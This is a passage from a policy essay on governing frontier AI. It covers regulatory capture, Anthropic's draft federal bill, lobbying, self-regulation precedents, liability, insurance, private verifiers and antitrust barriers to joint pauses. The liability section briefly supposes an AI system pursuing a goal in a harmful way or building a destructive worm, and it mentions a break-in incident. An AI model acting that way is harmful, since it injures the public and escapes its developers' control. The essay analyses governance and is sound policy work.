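The opposite charge is that companies get weak rules passed to prevent strict ones. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) examine how companies use "AI safety" against regulatory oversight. They cite Amodei's 2024 response to California's SB 1047, in which he stressed how new the science was.

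Anthropic's draft federal bill has attracted the most criticism of this kind. When Politico published it in October, Charlie Bullock gave the company some credit but said the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act in two main ways: it gave officials almost no power to write new rules and much less power to shut a model down in an emergency. He thought the draft was better on auditors' access to information. He also allowed that someone who took safety seriously might limit officials' powers for fear that a president would use them against a company he disliked. Bullock's comments appear in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*.

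Bullock had become much harsher by 30 November. After Amodei's essay on legislation, Bullock wrote that Anthropic's lobbying was consistent with a company that wanted to race towards self-improving AI "with as little oversight from democratically accountable bodies as possible", as Common Dreams reports. He predicted that Anthropic would keep opposing strong bills, but said he would love to be wrong.

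A weak federal law may add some protection if it leaves state laws alone, but may reduce protection if it pre-empts them. In June, Anthropic had written that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Mowshowitz thought the draft fell well short of a strong law and feared that the outgoing Republican Congress would pass it before Democrats took over. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the bill might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now and could delay stronger regulation.

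Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company had turned its June framework into a draft for a few congressional offices that had asked what a bill might look like. He said some members of Congress would not support any law that left states free to regulate as they liked, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted. But he agreed that the draft needed improvement, and promised to make clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut a model down. Mowshowitz reproduces the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and finds it inadequate.

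The known facts fit both explanations. A company that wanted weak rules would have circulated a bill like this one, but so might a company that wanted strong rules and expected a Republican Congress to reject them. The second explanation is less plausible for the limits on shutting models down, because those limits protect Anthropic directly. It will be even less plausible if the company offers the same terms to the new Congress.

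### Lobbying and election spending

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, 61 per cent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Their filings total only $5.79 million: $2.15 million for Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) explains that Nvidia used a different accounting method. Older companies still spend more, and Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

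Anthropic, which asks for regulation, has spent more on lobbying than OpenAI this year. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* reports that Anthropic spent $3.53 million in the first six months and OpenAI spent $2.22 million. By the end of September, the totals were $5.64 million for Anthropic and $3.75 million for OpenAI. Lobbying filings list subjects but not what a company asked for, so they do not show whether Anthropic lobbied for strong or weak rules.

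Election spending is larger and easier to interpret. Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by OpenAI president Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, supports candidates who want faster development and a single national set of rules. Rival groups, including the Anthropic-backed Public First, want stronger safeguards. By 20 October, Leading the Future had spent about $34 million on the 2026 elections and the rival groups about $39 million, according to CNBC figures cited in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*.

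Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, attracted by far the most spending. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks spent $21.3 million on his congressional primary, and CNBC's figures suggest that his supporters outspent his opponents by nearly two to one. He lost by 39 per cent to 35.

Earle (2026) reports in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* that Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First's advocacy arm. Sledge reports that the company barred spending its money on elections, though a gift restricted this way can free other money for campaigning.

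Campaign spending achieved less in November. Most of the Republicans backed by AI committees lost, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Candidates backed by groups favouring safeguards also had mixed results, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

Stigler's theory applies best when voters are not paying attention, and many now pay attention to AI. In CNBC's survey, 52 per cent of registered voters wanted companies to pause advanced AI until Congress passed rules, and 32 per cent did not. This attention makes it harder for a company to defeat a popular bill outright, but it does much less to stop the company from weakening details that few voters will read, such as the definition of an "imminent" risk.

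### Official approval as cover

Westover and Sheffield doubt that regulators can tell how dangerous a model is. They fear that Amodei's proposals could lead to safety-washing, in which companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". This could happen without any lobbying if an honest official approves a dangerous model by mistake and customers, investors and legislators then relax.

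The Boeing 737 MAX shows that a regulator's approval can make a company's safety analysis look better tested than it is. The FAA relied on Boeing's analysis when it certified the plane, and airlines bought it and other countries admitted it largely because of that certification.

The alternative to a flawed approval, though, is often no outside examination. An evaluator who catches one in three dangerous models is still useful, provided nobody treats a pass as proof of safety. Legislators can make that mistake less likely by having evaluators publish what they could not test, and by keeping companies liable for carelessness even after a pass, as Amodei proposes.

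### Where influence works on rules and standards

A company can influence a fixed rule mainly while legislators are writing it, but it gets another chance to influence a standard each time an official applies it.

Suppose two of the models a regulator will judge are dangerous, and companies have a 30 per cent chance of swaying any official decision. Under a standard, officials decide each case separately, so there is a 51 per cent chance that they approve at least one dangerous model. Under a fixed rule, the only decision companies can sway is the drafting. There is a 30 per cent chance that they weaken the rule and both dangerous models get through; otherwise, neither does. The average number of dangerous releases is 0.6 either way, but if even one could be catastrophic, the rule is safer because it is more likely to prevent both.

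The advantage disappears if companies respond by putting all their effort into weakening the draft and their chance of success rises above 51 per cent. They have a strong reason to try, because changes won at that stage last for years. Wei's interviewees said companies in Europe had pressed for higher compute thresholds in the AI Act so that it would cover fewer models. California's legislators likewise raised the revenue threshold in their bill while it was still a draft.

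Bright-line rules have an advantage here because journalists and campaigners can watch one draft rule more easily than 20 confidential assessments. It is also easier to see when officials fail to enforce a rule. If the law forbids release without a tester's report and a company releases a model without one, everybody can see that the regulator has done nothing. A regulator enforcing a duty of reasonable care can say that it considered the matter and was satisfied.

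### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to write the law in public, which legislators could do routinely by publishing any draft text that a company gives them. Politico published Anthropic's draft AI safety bill on 16 October, and by 20 October the company had said it would revise the draft, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

Inviting public comments is a weaker safeguard. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) cites Jason and Susan Yackee, whose 2006 study examined about 30 American federal rules and almost 1,700 comments. They found that agencies tended to change rules to suit businesses but not other commenters. Campaign groups may need their own money and technical staff to benefit much from an invitation to comment.

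Legislators could also stop developers from choosing and paying their own testers. New York and Illinois already charge large developers for the cost of regulating them. A state could use a similar charge to pay for testing, and could assign the testers itself, as California's expert panel has suggested for auditors. Testers would still face some pressure, because they attend the same events as developers and may want to work for one later. Barring testers from taking such jobs for a year or two would help, but it would also make testers harder to recruit.

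If the regulator is unwilling to act, the law could let outsiders sue. American environmental laws, such as the Clean Water Act of 1972, let citizens take polluters to court when officials do not. These suits work best when the law sets a fixed limit, because the polluter's own monitoring reports can prove the breach. An AI law could let anyone sue a developer that released a model without the required test. In federal court, plaintiffs would have to show that the breach harmed them, which is difficult before a disaster. Rivals might also pay for suits to delay each other. A legislature could limit both problems by allowing suits only for clear breaches, such as a missing report, and having state courts hear them.

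Finally, Congress could leave state law in place. A company that captured a federal agency would still be subject to the laws of California, New York and Illinois. But companies can influence states too, as the weakening of the RAISE Act showed, and following several sets of rules costs more than following one. A federal minimum that states may exceed would keep state law as a fallback while reducing the differences between states' rules.

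### Rules, discretion or drafts

The risk of capture is a good argument against rules that require permission to compete, but a weak one against rules that apply only to companies already spending billions. It is a stronger argument against giving officials discretion, especially when they depend on the company for their facts, as the FAA did. Legislators cannot avoid discretion altogether, because someone has to use judgement while tests remain as uncertain as METR's, but they can give it to people the developer did not choose and does not pay.

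The strongest objections are to particular drafts. A fixed rule that has a $500 million floor and lets developers choose their own auditors may be easier to capture than a flexible standard applied by a well-funded regulator. The most suspect clauses are those that would stop anyone else from acting if the regulator failed, and a company acting in good faith could do without most of them. Examples include Anthropic's proposed ban on suspension by other agencies, and pre-emption that takes effect before the federal duties do.

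## Alternatives to fixed legal rules

A legislature that doubts it can write good rules, or protect them from lobbyists, may prefer an alternative. The main ones are self-regulation, liability, private verification and agreements between developers. To replace a fixed rule, each would have to reduce what a developer gains by relaxing its safeguards before its rivals do. It would also have to take effect before a catastrophe, because harms such as an epidemic can't be undone.

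### Self-regulation in the chemical industry

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent, and most people did not distinguish between companies. The industry's main American trade association responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that all members had to adopt. It had ten guiding principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices.

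The codes covered how companies organised their work, not what they achieved. One called for "ongoing reduction" of waste without giving an amount, so a company could arguably comply by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress every year with no required outside check, and the association had never expelled one for falling short. A member of its board described the approach as gentle persuasion with no force behind it.

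In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme reduced pollution. They followed 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions reports that plants must file with the federal government. They gave more weight to chemicals for which a smaller spill counts as an emergency. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then estimated normal emissions for a plant of a given size and type, and measured how far each plant was above or below that figure.

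Companies with worse records than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. Members also improved more slowly than non-members in the main comparison. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but few companies joined or left during the period, so this comparison could detect little. King and Lenox were cautious about claiming that the programme made members worse, but more confident that it had not made them improve faster than non-members.

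The study's models explained only a small part of the variation between companies. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The programme covered more than emissions, and it may have had more effect in other areas, such as preventing accidents. The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After 1990 members improved at the same pace as before, while non-members improved faster than they had, perhaps because the programme drew public attention to them.

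Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, identifies three weaknesses in self-regulation schemes. Companies with poor records may join to improve their reputation, members may do little after joining, and others may leave the work to more careful rivals. The whole industry shares the damage from a scandal, but each company keeps all the money it saves by neglecting the code. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code, therefore barely changed what a company gained by relaxing its standards before its rivals did.

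The programme later became stricter, and by 2002 it had a compulsory security scheme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King has since argued, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, that successful schemes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and often on third parties to check compliance.

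### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident. Joseph Rees, a scholar of regulation whom King and Lenox cite, judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of further accidents. Unlike the chemical association, INPO could turn to a powerful regulator. It twice shared its assessment of a member with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which did its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown.

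| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies involved | 130 to 160 | Fewer | A handful |
| Competition between them | Ordinary | Weaker, because of government regulation | Intense |
| Who checks their work | The companies themselves | INPO and the regulator | Mostly the companies, with some outside evaluators |
| Who can stop a careless company | Nobody within the scheme | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission | The European Commission, but no American safety regulator |

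Frontier AI has few developers, just as INPO, the US nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, has few member companies, and this makes it easier for them to watch one another. But AI developers face stronger competition. An electricity company with a local monopoly keeps its customers while a reactor is shut for repairs, whereas a developer that withholds a model can lose business within weeks. There is also no American regulator to which the AI industry could report a careless member.

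The Frontier Model Forum is the nearest thing AI has to a trade association for safety. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so xAI was not a member. Members share some information about safety but have published few details of how they do it. The White House accord adds outside auditors for the companies that signed it, but if a company ignores the auditors, they have nobody to report the company to. A legislature could create a regulator with the power to stop a company, which would give AI self-regulation backed by law, as the nuclear industry has.

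### How liability puts a price on risk

People injured by a careless company can usually sue it for the cost of their injuries. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent that harm, and legislators don't have to decide which safeguards it should use.

Suppose a developer could earn an extra $200 million by skipping a month of safety work, but skipping it would raise the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe by 1 percentage point. If the developer had to pay for all the harm, its expected damages would rise by 1 per cent of $100 billion, or $1 billion, so it would do the safety work. The threat of a lawsuit would remove the gain from being the first to relax safety, and it would do so before anyone was hurt.

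Existing law may already have some of this effect. Wildeford cites *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, which considers three ways a developer might be liable. The developer might carelessly build a system that creates a destructive computer worm, its system might pursue a goal in a harmful way, or it might fail to take reasonable steps against misuse.

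Courts often decide what is reasonable by looking at what similar companies do. Wildeford points out that a voluntary commitment can acquire legal force once enough companies follow it, because a company that doesn't will find it harder to argue that it took reasonable care. But if several developers drop a safeguard, the next one to drop it can cite them as evidence that it acted reasonably. American judges can still find a whole industry careless, as they did in 1932 in a case about tugboats without working radios, but a victim would find carelessness harder to prove.

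### When the harm is too large to pay for

If the developer in the example has only $10 billion, it cannot pay more than that in damages. Its expected damages then fall from $1 billion to $100 million, which is less than the $200 million it gains by skipping the work. If victims could prove their case only half the time, its expected damages would fall to $50 million.

Proof could be difficult because, after a biological attack, investigators might never learn which model the attacker had used, or whether he had learned anything from it that he could not have found elsewhere. The company might also argue that he would have got the same help from a rival's model, which is the reasoning behind the competitor clauses.

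In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes wider use of punitive damages. Courts can award these on top of compensation for the victim's loss, and normally do so to punish malicious or reckless behaviour. Weil would also let courts award them after a smaller accident that could have been a catastrophe, so that the company pays for the larger risk while it still has the money.

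Suppose skipping the safety work also creates a 20 per cent chance of a smaller accident that does $50 million of damage. The company could never pay $90 billion of the catastrophe's damage, which at a 1 per cent chance is an expected $900 million. To charge the company that amount through the smaller accident, a court would have to add punitive damages of $900 million divided by 20 per cent, or $4.5 billion. The company could afford that, and its expected payments would rise to about $1 billion again.

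| What the company expects to pay for | Expected payments | Cheaper choice, given a $200 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| All the harm from a catastrophe | $1 billion | Do the safety work |
| Only as much of that harm as it can afford | $100 million | Skip it |
| What it can afford, if victims win half their cases | $50 million | Skip it |
| What it can afford, plus smaller accidents with Weil's punitive damages | About $1 billion | Do the safety work |

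The court would need to estimate the chance and size of a catastrophe that had not happened, using the same weak evidence that regulators struggle with. The award would also be 90 times the victim's loss, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. A legislature might therefore have to act before judges could apply Weil's idea in full.

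Weil's proposal also works only if a smaller accident comes first and its victim is willing to sue. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face would be a natural test case, because it did limited damage but suggested a much greater danger. A model might, however, help a terrorist without any smaller accident coming first. Even so, the proposal would influence a company worried about money more than ordinary liability would, because the company would have to fear the more likely small accident as well as the unlikely large one.

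### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can make more money available for victims and make the company pay for its risks in advance. Suppose the law required the developer to carry $20 billion of cover for harm beyond its own $10 billion. An insurer that knew the company had skipped the safety work would charge about $200 million more, or 1 per cent of the cover. Skipping the work would then cost the company $300 million, including the $100 million it already expected to lose, and gain it $200 million, so the insurance could change the decision without covering the whole catastrophe.

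Insurance gives AI developers a reason to be careful only if the insurer can tell which ones are. If it can't, it has to charge careful and careless developers the same premium. Insurers normally judge risk from past claims, but there are none for an AI catastrophe. They would need to inspect developers and test models, or pay someone to do so, and would run into the same problems as METR.

An insurer has its own money at stake, which most evaluators do not. But it might refuse to insure developers at any price, because one disaster could bankrupt it. If every insurer refused, a legal duty to carry insurance would in effect ban frontier AI, even though legislators had not voted for a ban. A government could avoid this by insuring the largest losses itself. But unless it charged developers according to their risk, taxpayers would subsidise the least careful ones.

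### A market for regulators

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments let private companies write the detailed rules. The government would set a required outcome, such as a maximum level of risk, license private regulators that showed they could achieve it, and require each developer to hire one. The regulators would choose their own methods and compete for customers on cost and quality. The government would check their results and withdraw the licence of any that failed.

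Private regulation is meant to address the problem of rules going out of date. A private regulator could replace a useless test in a week and pay enough to hire people who understand frontier models. A law would still have to require developers to buy regulation, because a developer under competitive pressure has little reason to buy strict regulation if its rivals do without it.

The government must also be able to tell good private regulators from bad ones. For self-driving cars, it could count crashes per million miles. Counting doesn't work for rare catastrophes, because even a lenient regulator may go years without one. Suppose such a regulator approves five models a year, and each has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The chance that none of them causes a disaster is 95 per cent after one year and 78 per cent after five. The government would therefore have to retest some of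 the models itself, which would require much of the expertise it hoped to get from private regulators.

### California's verification laws

California adopted part of this idea in September 2026, when Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. Hadfield later joined other experts in advising him on his November recommendations, according to Random Lengths News.

Under SB 813, as described in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency will designate "independent verification organizations". A verifier assesses an AI system's risks and identifies the measurements and methods it used. It proposes its methods when it applies for designation, then reports on them every year to the agency and the legislature. The company being assessed may pay the verifier market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. By 1 January 2028, the agency must set criteria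 for verifiers and procedures for suspending or removing them for faults such as conflicts of interest or lax security.

The law does not require developers to hire a verifier. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". A developer that hires a verifier gets some help in court if someone sues it, because the audit is relevant evidence, though not conclusive.

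Under an earlier draft, a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise, according to the version history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Private bodies would have issued the certificates, and the state attorney general could not have modified their plans for controlling risk, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The presumption would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but it would also have let a lenient certifier sell protection from lawsuits, and so weakened liability as well. The final law avoids that danger, but it gives a developer facing close competition little reason to submit to a strict verifier.

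AB 1405 regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public registry by January 2029, after which only registered auditors may sell or carry out the audits that the law covers. Auditors may not have financial or other ties to a company that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Anyone may report misconduct, and the state can remove offenders from the registry. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The official digest of the final version mentions such a ban only during the audit, so auditors could apparently join the company soon after the audit ends.

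BSA, a trade association for software companies, objected that it was premature to designate verifiers when California had no general duty for private companies to undergo AI audits. BSA described the gap fairly, but a state that introduced the duty first would have nobody qualified to do the audits. Newsom has ordered officials to speed up both laws, and the compulsory testing in his November recommendations would close the gap for large developers.

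### Whether verifiers would race to the bottom

If developers choose their verifiers, the verifiers may compete by being lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the credit-rating agencies that rated the mortgage investments they sold, and the agencies gave top ratings to many investments that later failed.

Suppose a verifier has four customers that each pay it $5 million a year, and it could win a fifth by promising an easier inspection. It would earn $25 million instead of $20 million, but would earn nothing if the state noticed and removed it. Counting only one year's fees, leniency is profitable unless the state has at least a one-in-five chance of noticing. A verifier that expected to stay in business for decades would have more to lose from being removed. But there are so few frontier developers that losing even one customer for being strict could be serious.

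SB 813 bans tying verifiers' pay to their results, but verifiers would still be under pressure to report favorably, because a developer could decline to rehire one that gave it a bad report. Assigning verifiers to developers, as California's expert panel suggested for auditors, would remove most of that pressure. It would also end the competition on price and quality that Clark and Hadfield wanted, but the benefit of that competition is doubtful because developers may not want high-quality verification.

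### Agreements to slow down

Developers could also promise one another to keep their safeguards, but Felstead explains why American antitrust law may stop them. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. In most cases courts weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they usually condemn agreements to fix prices or restrict output without asking whether the parties had a good reason. A joint promise to delay new models could count as restricting output, much like an agreement among oil companies to pump less.

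He applies the law to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which all developers would pause work on similar models whenever one developer's model failed tests for dangerous capabilities. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme.

| Version | How it would work | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each developer decides alone, under public pressure | Little |
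| Pausing agreement | Developers sign a contract to pause together | Considerable |
| Shared auditor | Each developer promises the same auditor to pause when any model fails | Some, though the auditor's independence may help in court |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulation orders the pause | None |

The version with the least risk, apart from a law, is the one that competition does most to undermine.

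In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) thinks that many other kinds of cooperation, such as sharing accident reports, are probably lawful already. But companies may avoid them because an investigation would be expensive even if they won. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only ones they had already released. Felstead suggests that they may have excluded unreleased models because they feared regulators.

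Felstead proposes amending a 1993 law on joint research, under which courts must weigh the benefits of a qualifying venture and can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times the loss. The law excludes agreements that restrict output, but he would make an exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, last a limited time and are open to review. Congress could also exempt the sharing of information about AI dangers from antitrust law, as it did for cybersecurity threats in 2015.

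Without action by Congress, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could replace the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. Developers could also ask the Justice Department for its view of a particular plan. Either step would reassure developers, but Felstead notes that guidance cannot stop private lawsuits, and a new administration could change its enforcement priorities.

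Amodei still saw legal obstacles to some joint limits in September 2026. The White House accord that month could not remove them because only Congress can change the Sherman Act.

How much an exemption would achieve depends on whether the developers are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, allowing them to make promises and check that they are kept might be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, they would need a contract with penalties, and an exemption would help there too, because courts do not enforce illegal contracts. Neither kind of agreement would bind a developer that refused to join.

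### Which alternatives need a rule of their own

Neither ordinary liability nor a voluntary agreement between developers that the law already permits needs a new fixed rule. Both can start immediately and influence a developer's decisions before any harm is done. But they fail in the cases that worry people most. Liability fails when the harm is greater than the company can pay for, and an agreement fails when an important rival stays out.

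The stronger form of each alternative relies on a legal duty. Insurance puts a price on the largest risks only if careless companies have to buy it, and a regulatory market works only if every developer has to hire a regulator. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, needed the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could close a reactor. Even an antitrust exemption that let companies agree to pause development would need a defined trigger, or companies could use it to delay products for profit.

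A law requiring developers to have $20 billion of insurance on the day they release a model would be a bright-line rule, as would one requiring a report from a licensed verifier. Developers could not lawfully skip the check under either rule, but the insurer or verifier would still decide how strict it was.
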